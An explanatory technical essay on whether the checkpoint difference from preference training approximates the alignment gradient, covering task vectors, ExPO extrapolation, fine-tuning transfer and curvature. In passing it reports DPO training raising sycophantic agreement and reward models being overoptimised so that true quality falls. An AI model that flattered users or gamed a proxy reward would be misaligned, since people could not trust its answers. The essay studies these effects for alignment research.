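# When the fine-tuning delta is a good estimate of the alignment gradient direction

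## Preference training and the difference between two checkpoints

Preference training is a late stage of language model training in which developers adjust the model towards the kind of answers people prefer. They usually save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, before and after this stage. Each checkpoint is a long list of numbers, and because the two lists have the same length, anyone who has both can subtract the earlier one from the later one. The result, called the checkpoint difference, shows how much preference training changed each number.

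Since 2022, researchers have added such differences to other models, subtracted them to remove a behaviour, and scaled them up to move a model further than its training did. Much of this work assumes that the difference points, at least roughly, in the direction a further step of preference training would take. Whether it does depends on gradients and curvature, which can both be introduced with a toy model that has two numbers.

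### Weights, losses and gradients

A checkpoint stores the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into an answer. A model with two weights can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper, with one weight for each coordinate. In the same way, a model with seven billion weights is a point in a space of seven billion dimensions. The letter $\theta$ stands for this point, which training moves by adjusting the weights.

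The loss is a number that is higher the worse the model does on its training data. Suppose the toy model's loss is $L = w_1^2 + 4w_2^2$, which equals 13 at the point (3, 1). The gradient is a list of how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. At (3, 1) it is (6, 8). The gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, so a gradient step subtracts a small multiple of it from the weights. If the multiple (the learning rate) is 0.1, the weights move to (2.4, 0.2) and the loss drops to 5.92.

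The inner product of two directions is the sum of the products of their matching entries. At the new point the gradient is (4.8, 1.6), and its inner product with the old gradient, (6, 8), is 6 × 4.8 + 8 × 1.6 = 41.6. Most importantly, this is positive, so a short further move against the old gradient would still lower the loss. Cosine similarity is the inner product of two directions divided by the product of their lengths, so it lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and here it is 0.82. In very many dimensions, two random directions are almost exactly at right angles. For seven billion weights, their cosine similarity is typically around 0.00001 in magnitude, so even a value of 0.01 would be far above chance.

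The gradient changed between the two points because the loss is curved. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives, which describe how fast each slope changes as each weight moves. In the toy model it has 2 and 8 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the second slope changes four times as fast as the first. If every entry were zero, the gradient would be the same everywhere. For a model with seven billion weights, the table would have about 49 quintillion entries, so researchers never write it out. Instead, they compute its effect along one chosen direction at a time.

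### The stages of training

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. The resulting base model continues text and does little else. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that if it is given a question about the capital of France, it may well continue with the same question about Germany and Italy. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers then train the model on example questions with good answers, and it learns to reply. Preference training follows, using comparisons in which one answer to a prompt counts as better than another. Many recent recipes add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is correct, for instance by comparing it with a math problem's known solution.

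The Allen Institute for AI, for example, released the checkpoint from the end of every training stage of its Olmo 3 models, along with the data (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). Training the model with 32 billion weights took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors. Pretraining in the broad sense took about 47 of those days, and SFT, preference training and RLVR took the other nine. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports about 200,000 preference pairs for the 7-billion-weight version that reasons before it answers. No person chose between the answers in those pairs. According to Lambert, a model with 32 billion weights wrote the preferred answers and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected ones, on the theory that the model being trained learns from the contrast in quality.

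The order of training stages is not fixed. Lambert reports that by 2026 several developers were ending with a step in which one final model learns from several specialised ones. The difference between a base model and a finished product includes the effects of every stage in between. Only the difference between checkpoints taken immediately before and after preference training isolates its effect.

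### The objective of preference training

In the classical method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, a separate network with weights $\phi$ that gives a score $r_\phi(x,y)$ to an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. They fit it to the comparisons with the standard Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is $\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the scores are equal, this probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if $y_w$ scores 1 point higher and 95% if it scores 3 points higher.

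The language model then trains against these scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[\, r_\phi(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ answers $x$ with $y$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the model's own answers to them. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model from which training starts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers drawn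 from the trained model. The divergence is zero when both models assign the same probabilities. If the reference model gives two answers 50% each and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%, it is about 0.37.

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that divergence. Rafailov and colleagues show that the optimal model under this objective has probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. So if one answer's reward is 0.5 higher than another's, training to the optimum multiplies the odds in its favour by about 1.6 when $\beta$ is 1, and by about 148 when $\beta$ is 0.1. The penalty is meant to keep the model among the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and to stop it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring replies. It applies to the model's output probabilities and doesn't directly limit how far the weights can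 move.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turn the formula for the best model around, so that it expresses the reward in terms of probabilities: $r(x,y) = \beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute directly from pairs:

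$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \beta\,\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big),$$

$$\text{where}\quad s_\theta(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

Now $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of comparisons, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The shift $s_\theta(y)$ is the change in an answer's log-probability relative to the reference model, and the margin $m$ is $\beta$ times the amount by which the preferred answer's shift exceeds the rejected answer's. Because the margin depends only on this difference, it can grow even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1, and that training lowers the log-probability of the preferred answer by 1 and that of the rejected answer by 6. The margin rises from 0 to 0.5, and the loss on that pair falls from 0.69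 to 0.47. According to Lambert, DPO often lowers both probabilities in this way.

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

A step against the gradient makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the weight on each pair. At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so every margin $m$ is zero and every pair has weight one half. Later, the weight falls for pairs that the model orders correctly and rises for pairs that it gets wrong. The gradient at the end of training therefore weights the data differently from the gradient at the beginning.

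The DPO loss and the reward score are trained objectives, the quantities that a training run optimises. Developers want something broader and harder to write down, which is a model that is helpful, honest and safe, including on prompts unlike any in the data. $\Omega$ denotes this wanted objective, with higher values for better alignment. Benchmarks or human ratings can estimate $\Omega$ for a given model, but there is rarely a formula to differentiate. A direction in weight space is an improvement direction if it has a positive inner product with the gradient of $\Omega$.

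The objective being trained and the one that is wanted can diverge within a single stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B sycophantically agreed with the user. The rate more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed up through RLVR. Training only on preference pairs built from a strong and a weak model gave a higher rate than training only on pairs judged by a GPT model. The checkpoint difference from the DPO stage therefore points towards both lower DPO loss and more sycophantic agreement.

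### The checkpoint difference

Write $\theta_0$ for the weights of the start checkpoint, usually the SFT model, and $\theta_1$ for those of the end checkpoint. The checkpoint difference is

$$\Delta\theta = \theta_1 - \theta_0.$$

The difference between two checkpoints is also called a delta, task vector or diff vector. After the single step in the toy example, it is (−0.6, −0.8), exactly −0.1 times the starting gradient. Real training takes many steps. The published DPO recipe for a small model in the earlier OLMo 2 family runs for 2,955 steps, each on a batch of 128 pairs.

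The resulting change is small compared with the model's weights. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) reports the length of such differences as a fraction of the length of the full weight vector. The fraction is between 0.0001 and 0.001 for released DPO stages, about a tenth for SFT stages, and about a third for a stretch of pretraining. In the released Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models, 67 to 79% of the entries in the DPO difference are exactly zero, because developers store the weights in a 16-bit format that rounds small changes away.

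A small difference can still have a large effect on the model's output. Shiromani also compared each difference with random changes of equal size, computing how much each would change the model's next-token probabilities, as measured by KL divergence. SFT differences had about five times the effect of random ones, while DPO differences had from 378 to more than 22,000 times the effect. The difference left by preference training is therefore a very unusual direction, but not necessarily a good one, since KL divergence counts changes for the worse as well as for the better.

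### From task vectors to extrapolation

Arithmetic on such differences goes back to *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022). The paper defines a task vector as the weights after fine-tuning on a task minus the weights before. The researchers set out to show experimentally that this vector is a direction in weight space along which performance on the task improves. Adding the vectors for two image-recognition tasks gave one model that kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised models. When they added the vectors for all eight tasks, the model kept 91.2%.

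They also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments, computed the task vector and subtracted it from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly the model predicts, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed nothing. Gradient ascent, which follows the gradient step by step to increase the loss on toxic text, eliminated the toxic outputs but made the model unusable, with a perplexity above ten billion. Subtracting the difference between two checkpoints thus worked better here than following the gradient, which suggests that a task vector can be useful even if it doesn't match the gradient.

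These experiments concerned ordinary supervised tasks. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, brought the idea to preference training with a method they named ExPO. They began by averaging the weights of an SFT model and its preference-trained successor, and found that the mixture usually earned a reward score between the two. They then asked whether the preference-trained model might itself be such a halfway point, with a better model further along the same line. To reach it they extrapolate:

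$$\theta_2 = \theta_1 + \alpha\,\Delta\theta,$$

where the coefficient $\alpha$ sets how far past the end checkpoint to go. They describe the move as a "global gradient update", on the argument that alignment presumably rises all the way from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$ and should go on rising for a while. To test it they needed models whose developers had published both checkpoints, which excluded well-known families such as Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen. The paper appeared at the ACL conference in 2025 under a new title.

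The method relies on the claim that the checkpoint difference points in roughly the same direction as the gradient of the preference objective. A positive inner product between the two at $\theta_1$ is enough for a sufficiently short extra step along the difference to improve the objective. In the toy example, the difference and the downhill direction at the end point have a cosine similarity of 0.82, and continuing past the end point by half the original step lowers the loss from 5.92 to 4.57. Continuing by twice the original step instead raises the loss to 9.28, because it curves upwards along the line.

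### What depends on the claim

If the claim holds, a model can be aligned somewhat further with very little computation. Extrapolation needs no gradients or new training data, only a few trial values of $\alpha$ and a way to score the results. Zheng and colleagues note that one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory is enough for a model with seven billion weights, far less hardware than training would require.

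Developers could also shorten training by running only a fraction of the usual steps, enough to find the direction, and then multiplying the weight change to cover the remaining distance. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a DPO model trained for 20% of the steps and then extrapolated outperformed the fully trained one. This use depends more heavily on the delta being a good estimate of the direction, since the early delta has to replace most of the run.

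Another use is the transfer of updates between models. When a developer releases a new base model, everyone who fine-tuned the old one would normally have to fine-tune again. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) subtracted the weights of the Llama 3.0 8B base model from those of its instruction-following version and added the difference to the Llama 3.1 8B base model. This difference includes the effects of both SFT and preference training. Without any further training, the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 36.4 to 83.3, slightly above the 80.5 of Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct. The gain on MATH was smaller, from 19.3 to 29.9, compared with 50.3 for Meta's model.

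A fine-tuning difference transfers to another checkpoint only if it is also an improvement direction there, which depends on how far apart the two checkpoints are. In a controlled test, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned several pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on the same mathematics data, then added the weight differences from some checkpoints to others. Before fine-tuning, the last checkpoint scored 65.5 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Adding the difference from the nearest checkpoint raised its score to 77.1, compared with 75.5 from fine-tuning it directly, while adding the difference from the earliest checkpoint lowered it to 19.6.

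Adding or subtracting a vector to change one behaviour works only if the vector contains that behaviour and little else. Ilharco and colleagues obtained such a vector for reducing toxicity by fine-tuning on a dataset of toxic comments chosen for the purpose. Ordinary preference training rewards tone, length, accuracy and caution all at once, so the difference between the checkpoints before and after it combines changes in all of them.

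## What would make the difference a good estimate

People who say that a checkpoint difference points along the gradient can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another. In terms of the wanted objective $\Omega$, there are four versions of the claim:

- (a) The difference is an improvement direction at the start checkpoint, so $\nabla\Omega(\theta_0)\cdot\Delta\theta > 0$.
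- (b) It is an improvement direction at the end checkpoint, so $\nabla\Omega(\theta_1)\cdot\Delta\theta > 0$.
- (c) Its cosine similarity with the gradient is high, so few other directions of the same length would raise $\Omega$ much faster.
- (d) The slope predicts the size of the gain over the whole distance moved, so $\Omega(\theta_1+\alpha\Delta\theta)-\Omega(\theta_1)\approx\alpha\,\nabla\Omega(\theta_1)\cdot\Delta\theta$.

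A high cosine implies a positive inner product at the point of measurement, but a positive inner product only requires an angle below 90 degrees. Even when the direction is good, the slope can mispredict how much the loss will fall. In the toy model with two weights, the slope at the end point predicts that a further half step will lower the loss by 2.08, but the loss falls by only 1.35. For two further steps, the same formula gives a loss of −2.40, which is impossible for a sum of squares.

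Extrapolation starts at $\theta_1$, so the difference must be an improvement direction there, though it doesn't need a high cosine with the gradient. The slope at $\theta_1$ must also roughly predict the gain over the full distance the model moves, but the gain can fall short of the prediction as long as it stays positive.

Other uses of the difference have other requirements. Adding a small fraction of it to the start checkpoint, to get a mild dose of preference training, requires the difference to be an improvement direction at $\theta_0$. Adding all of it gives $\theta_1$, so none of the four claims is needed. When Lin and colleagues moved a difference to another base model, they relied on it raising performance from a third set of weights. Slopes at $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ can't establish that. Using extrapolation to replace most of a training run depends heavily on the slope staying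 accurate, because the extrapolated stretch can be several times as long as the trained one. A high cosine matters most to someone who treats the difference as a copy of the gradient, for instance to work out which weights alignment depends on.

### Better than at the start, but past the peak

The most tempting mistake is to infer from a successful training run that the next step in the same direction will help too. One weight is enough to show why this doesn't follow. Suppose that

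$$\Omega(\theta) = -(\theta-0.8)^2,\qquad \theta_0=0,\qquad \theta_1=1.$$

Training improves $\Omega$ from −0.64 to −0.04. But the slope, $-2(\theta-0.8)$, is 1.6 at the start and −0.4 at the end, because training went past the peak at $\theta = 0.8$. Increasing $\theta$ further lowers $\Omega$, which is −0.09 at $\theta = 1.1$.

By the mean value theorem, a smooth function that rises by 0.6 over a distance of 1 has a slope of 0.6 somewhere in between, and here that happens at $\theta=0.5$. With billions of weights, the theorem applies along the straight line between the checkpoints, so at some point on that line $\nabla\Omega\cdot\Delta\theta$ equals the improvement, $\Omega(\theta_1)-\Omega(\theta_0)$, which is positive. That point need not be at either checkpoint, so the improvement establishes neither (a) nor (b).

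Scoring mixtures of the two checkpoints gives more information. In the example, a mixture of 10% start and 90% end scores −0.01, better than the end checkpoint, so the peak comes before the end checkpoint. Zheng and colleagues scored such mixtures for several released models with two reward models, and the scores kept rising all the way to $\theta_1$. As far as the reward models can be trusted, this is much better evidence of a positive slope at $\theta_1$ than a comparison of the two checkpoints alone.

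Real training runs do go past their peak. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model stand in for human judges and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The gold reward rose at first and later fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold reward in their reinforcement learning runs followed the curve

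$$G(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at $d=e^{a/b}$, about 2.7 times as far out. So for almost two thirds of the distance over which the model is better than it was at the start, further optimisation is making it worse.

DPO has the same problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion weights to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human ones. When the KL constraint was loose, most runs of the largest model gave their best summaries within the first quarter of the data and then got worse.

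These curves follow training runs, which may not be straight lines through weight space, so they don't give the sign of the slope along $\Delta\theta$. But they do make it unsafe to infer a positive slope from the model's overall improvement.

### What counts as a high cosine

The chance level for the cosine between the gradient and a random direction in $n$ dimensions is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size. If we rotate the axes so that the gradient lies along the first one, the cosine is the first entry of the random direction, scaled to length 1. The squared entries of that scaled vector add up to 1, so they average $1/n$, and a typical entry has a size of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. For 7 billion weights, this is about 0.000012.

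A cosine of 0.01 is far above that level, but it means that only 0.01% of the difference's squared length (the square of the cosine) lies along the gradient. To first order, moving along this difference raises $\Omega$ by a hundredth as much as moving the same distance along the gradient. Matching that gain would require moving 100 times as far, with more room for curvature to interfere and for the component at right angles to the gradient to change other behaviours.

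The cosine expected by chance rises if both vectors are concentrated in the same few weights. If two random vectors both lay within the same 5% of 7 billion weights, their typical cosine would be about 0.00005. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released checkpoints and found that reinforcement learning and preference training usually left between 68.5 and 96% of the weights effectively unchanged, while SFT left only 6 to 15% unchanged. Exceptions include a Zephyr model in which DPO changed more than 90% of the weights.

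This matters most when someone compares two checkpoint differences. In the experiments of Mukherjee and colleagues, two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. If the gradient is spread evenly over all the weights, however, the original figure of $1/\sqrt{n}$ still applies, no matter how sparse the difference is.

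A direction can have a seemingly good cosine with a vector and still miss most of it. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) reports an experiment that fitted a direction to the first 75 steps of an RLVR run and extended it to predict the later weights. The average cosine between the predicted and real weight changes, computed separately for each block of weights, fell from 0.72 to 0.35 by step 500. At a cosine of 0.35, the predicted direction accounts for only about 12% of the real change's squared length. The predicted change was also 2.7 times as long as the real one, which the cosine doesn't show because it doesn't depend on length.

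### The argument behind ExPO

Zheng and colleagues justify their extrapolation method with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point by its value there plus its slope times the distance from that point. They expand around different points in different versions of the paper, and the choice of point affects what the argument can support.

An early version, from spring 2024, expands around the end checkpoint:

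$$\Omega(\theta_1+\alpha\Delta\theta)\approx\Omega(\theta_1)+\alpha\,\nabla\Omega(\theta_1)\cdot\Delta\theta.$$

The expansion implies that a short enough extrapolation helps if the slope at $\theta_1$ is positive. It doesn't show that the slope is positive, which must be assumed or measured separately. In the example with one weight, where the slope is −0.4, the formula gives −0.08 at $\theta=1.1$, close to the true −0.09, so it correctly predicts that extrapolating would not help.

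The version that Zheng and colleagues posted in April 2025 expands around the start checkpoint instead:

$$\Omega(\theta_0+\gamma\Delta\theta)\approx\Omega(\theta_0)+\gamma\,\nabla\Omega(\theta_0)\cdot\Delta\theta.$$

Setting $\gamma=1$ gives the end checkpoint, so the unknown slope must be roughly the gain from training, $\Omega(\theta_1)-\Omega(\theta_0)$. Setting $\gamma=1+\alpha$ then gives

$$\Omega(\theta_1+\alpha\Delta\theta)\approx\Omega(\theta_1)+\alpha\,\big[\Omega(\theta_1)-\Omega(\theta_0)\big].$$

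This is a much stronger result, since it needs no gradient and also predicts the size of the gain. Extrapolating by $\alpha=0.5$ should add half as much as training did. But the formula must now hold from $\theta_0$ to the extrapolated model, with a nearly constant slope. This assumption excludes the case where $\Omega$ has already peaked. In the one-weight example, the formula predicts +0.02 at $\theta=1.1$, although $\Omega$ never exceeds zero.

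The formula also gives no best value of $\alpha$, because the predicted gain keeps growing with $\alpha$, so the value is chosen by search. At the values Zheng and colleagues selected for four DPO models, the measured gains in reward were 44 to 83% of the predicted gains. Moving in this direction therefore improved reward, but not at a constant rate as $\alpha$ increased.

Spelled out, the case for extrapolation has five premises:

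1. $\Omega$ is smooth, so it has a gradient that changes gradually.
2. The step $\Delta\theta$ is small enough for the first-order formula to hold along it and for some way past it.
3. $\Omega$ is still rising along $\Delta\theta$ at $\theta_1$.
4. Training stopped well short of the best point on the line, which leaves room for a step of useful size.
5. The quantity that training raised is the one people want.

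Smoothness is the easiest assumption to accept. A model's average reward is the sum of the rewards for all possible answers, each weighted by the answer's probability. Those probabilities change smoothly with the model's weights, so the average reward does too, even if each answer is scored only as right or wrong. A benchmark that scores only the model's most likely answer may not be smooth, because the score can jump when a different answer becomes the most likely. Even a smooth function can bend sharply over a short distance, so we can't infer much from smoothness alone about how far the formula will hold.

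### Is the step small?

Zheng and colleagues give three reasons to expect preference training to change the weights only slightly. Methods such as RLHF and DPO include a KL constraint. Preference training also tends to use low learning rates, such as 0.0000005, and few steps, often 400 to 500. Finally, they measured the weight change in one Zephyr model and found a norm (length) of 0.0357 for DPO, compared with 0.9882 for SFT.

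The observation seems sound. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a model with 4 billion weights, where reinforcement learning moved the weights much less than the earlier SFT had. It is more doubtful that the KL penalty is the cause. Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning with and without the penalty, and 69.8% of the weights stayed unchanged with it, compared with 68.8% without. They attribute the sparse changes mainly to training on answers close to those the model already gives. However, they measured how many weights changed, and the penalty could still affect how far each one moved.

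A bigger problem is that a small change in the weights can have large effects. Gao and colleagues point out that a tiny but well-aimed change can alter a model's behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. Shiromani found that DPO differences change the output hundreds or thousands of times as much as random changes of equal length, which suggests that preference training makes this sort of change. The Taylor argument holds only if the slope of $\Omega$ stays roughly constant along the step. A norm of 0.0357 can't establish that, because it depends on the curvature in that direction.

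### Did training stop too early?

The KL penalty gives better support to the idea that training stops short. Write $R(\theta)$ for the average reward and $K(\theta)$ for the KL divergence from the start checkpoint, so that RLHF maximises $R-\beta K$. If the run has converged, the gradient of this combination is zero at $\theta_1$, and therefore

$$\nabla R(\theta_1)\cdot\Delta\theta = \beta\,\nabla K(\theta_1)\cdot\Delta\theta.$$

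The divergence is zero at $\theta_0$ and will normally still be growing at $\theta_1$ as the model moves further along the line. The right-hand side is then positive, so the reward is still rising at the end of training. Only the penalty keeps the model from moving further, and extrapolation partly undoes the penalty's effect.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, too, the penalty acted much like early stopping. It made the gold reward level off sooner but didn't much change the gold reward reached at a given KL divergence. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

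The case is weaker for DPO, because its loss has no separate penalty to balance against the reward. The loss on a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so the gradient from a pair that the model already orders correctly never acts to shrink the margin. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) discuss an earlier theoretical argument that DPO therefore fails to enforce its KL constraint effectively. They found that $\beta$ still influenced how far the models drifted. But the IPO loss, which aims for a fixed margin and penalises overshooting it, generally kept the divergence lower and seemed less prone to over-optimisation.

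The reward may still be rising where the wanted objective is not. In the one-weight example, suppose the reward is $R(\theta)=-(\theta-2)^2$, with a KL penalty of $\theta^2$. Training from 0 maximises the reward minus the penalty and stops at $\theta_1=1$, where the reward still has a slope of 2. Extrapolating to 1.5 improves the reward from −1 to −0.25. But training has already passed the peak of the wanted objective $\Omega$ at 0.8, so the same step lowers $\Omega$ from −0.04 to −0.49. The DPO loss can also be uninformative about what people want. Rafailov and colleagues found no strong relationship between a checkpoint's loss and the quality of its summaries.

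How far a model should move depends partly on how much preference data stands behind the reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a simplified problem in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the best achievable gain grows roughly like

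$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}.$$

The KL divergence budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget leaves improvements unused, and a larger one risks optimising for errors in the reward model. The rule closely fitted the results of tests with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a reward model with 70 billion weights. It means that 100 times as much data justifies only about 4.6 more units of KL divergence. Two models with equally long checkpoint differences can thus have very different amounts of room left for further optimisation, depending on how far their outputs have already moved and how many comparisons they learned from.

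## How a sum of gradients drifts away from the gradient

Plain gradient descent changes a model's weights only by subtracting gradients, so the checkpoint difference is the total of everything it subtracted. Suppose a run takes $k$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ on a loss $L$, and passes through the weights $\theta^{(0)}=\theta_0,\ \theta^{(1)},\dots,\theta^{(k)}=\theta_1$. Then

$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\nabla L\big(\theta^{(j)}\big).$$

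This is exact, however curved the loss is. The sum runs from the gradient at $\theta_0$ to the gradient one step before $\theta_1$, so it leaves out the gradient at $\theta_1$, which is the one that matters for extrapolation. The omission is harmless if the gradient hardly turns during training, but if it turns a lot, $\Delta\theta$ mixes directions that may no longer match the gradient at $\theta_1$.

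In the toy loss $w_1^2+4w_2^2$, the gradient turns noticeably within two steps. Starting from (3, 1) with a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent subtracts a tenth of (6, 8) and then a tenth of (4.8, 1.6), so the difference between the final and initial weights is (−1.08, −0.96). Its cosine similarity with the downhill direction is 0.98 at the start but 0.80 at the end point, (1.92, 0.04). The second weight has almost reached its best value by then, but the difference still includes the large early step that moved it there.

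Every gradient in the sum is a gradient of the trained objective, so the identity implies nothing about the wanted objective $\Omega$, even when all the gradients point the same way.

### One full-batch step

*On Task Vectors and Gradients* (Zhou, Solombrino et al., 2025) uses this arithmetic to explain why adding the differences from several tasks can produce one model that does them all. The paper assumes full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses the gradient over the entire dataset. Suppose a model is trained for one step on each task separately, and the differences are summed, scaled by a coefficient, and added to the starting model. The result is exactly the model that one step of joint training on all the tasks would give, with the learning rate $\eta$ multiplied by the same coefficient. After more steps, the two models differ by a term proportional to $\eta^2$, plus smaller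 terms.

Zhou and colleagues state the equality for one epoch (one pass through the data), and *Model Merging* (2026) repeats this. The condition is easy to misread, because an epoch of full-batch training is a single step. Language models train on minibatches, small samples of the data, so the exact equality would cover only the first of the hundreds or thousands of steps in a preference run.

A second-order error sounds small, but its size depends on the number of steps as well as the learning rate. Write $g$ for the gradient at $\theta_0$ and $H$ for the Hessian there. After $j$ steps the weights have moved by about $-\eta j g$, so the gradient has changed to about $g-\eta jHg$. Adding these up for a single task gives

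$$\Delta\theta=-\eta k\,g+\eta^2\,\frac{k(k-1)}{2}\,Hg+O(\eta^3).$$

The OLMo 2 recipe has 2,955 steps, so the factor $k(k-1)/2$ is about 4.4 million. Along a direction with curvature $h$, the second term is $\eta h(k-1)/2$ times as large as the first. The fine-tuning delta therefore follows the starting gradient only while the product of learning rate, curvature and number of steps is small.

The same factor appears in the upper bound that Zhou and colleagues prove for their own error term. That bound covers only feed-forward networks, which are simpler than the transformers behind language models, and it is very loose. For networks with the common ReLU activation, it includes the maximum amount each layer can stretch its input, multiplied across all layers and then cubed. With twelve layers that can each double the length of their input, the result is about 69 billion. So the theorem shows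 where the error comes from, but can't establish that it is small in a given model.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned models on seven image-recognition benchmarks and compared the gradients from different epochs. Over the first five epochs, every gradient had a cosine above 0.8 with the first epoch's gradient. If each vector in a sum has a cosine of at least 0.8 with some direction, the sum does too, so a fine-tuning delta made of these gradients would still point mostly along the first one. The first epoch also contributed the largest share of the total gradient length. Merging models after one epoch gave about the same multitask accuracy as merging fully trained ones.

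This is decent evidence that a difference can resemble the gradient at the start checkpoint. The evidence is weaker for the end checkpoint, because gradients that shrink during training leave the loss with a shallower slope there. Zhou and colleagues also note that their theory doesn't cover minibatch noise and doesn't apply exactly to Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models.

### From the gradient to the Newton step

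If the loss is quadratic, its Hessian $H$ is the same everywhere and there is an exact formula for any number of steps. Let $d_j$ be the displacement from $\theta_0$ after $j$ steps. The gradient there is $g+Hd_j$, so each step gives

$$d_{j+1}=d_j-\eta\,(g+Hd_j)=(I-\eta H)\,d_j-\eta g,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Starting from $d_0=0$ and repeating this $k$ times yields

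$$\Delta\theta=-\big(I-(I-\eta H)^k\big)H^{-1}g.$$

The formula is easier to understand one principal direction (eigenvector of $H$) at a time. Along a direction with initial slope $g_i$ and curvature $h_i$, the fraction of the slope that remains after $k$ steps is $r_i=(1-\eta h_i)^k$, and the weights move by $-(1-r_i)\,g_i/h_i$.

Early in training, $1-r_i$ is close to $k\eta h_i$, so the curvature cancels and the movement is about $-k\eta g_i$, a multiple of the gradient. Late in training, $r_i$ is close to zero and the movement is about $-g_i/h_i$, the Newton step, which goes straight to the minimum of the quadratic. *DisTaC* (Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expression, $-H^{-1}g$, for a fine-tuned model that has converged close to its starting point. Steep directions converge sooner than flat ones, so a real fine-tuning delta can be a Newton step in some directions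 and still a gradient step in others.

The formula also gives the slope that remains along the difference at the end checkpoint:

$$-\nabla L(\theta_1)\cdot\Delta\theta=\sum_i \frac{r_i\,(1-r_i)}{h_i}\,g_i^2.$$

If every curvature is positive and the learning rate is small enough that $\eta h_i<1$, every term is positive. The difference is then a descent direction for the trained loss at $\theta_1$, however long training lasted. But each term shrinks to zero as $r_i$ does, and the possible reduction in loss shrinks with it. With $\eta h_i$ between 1 and 2, training jumps across the minimum at every step, and the term is negative after an odd number of steps.

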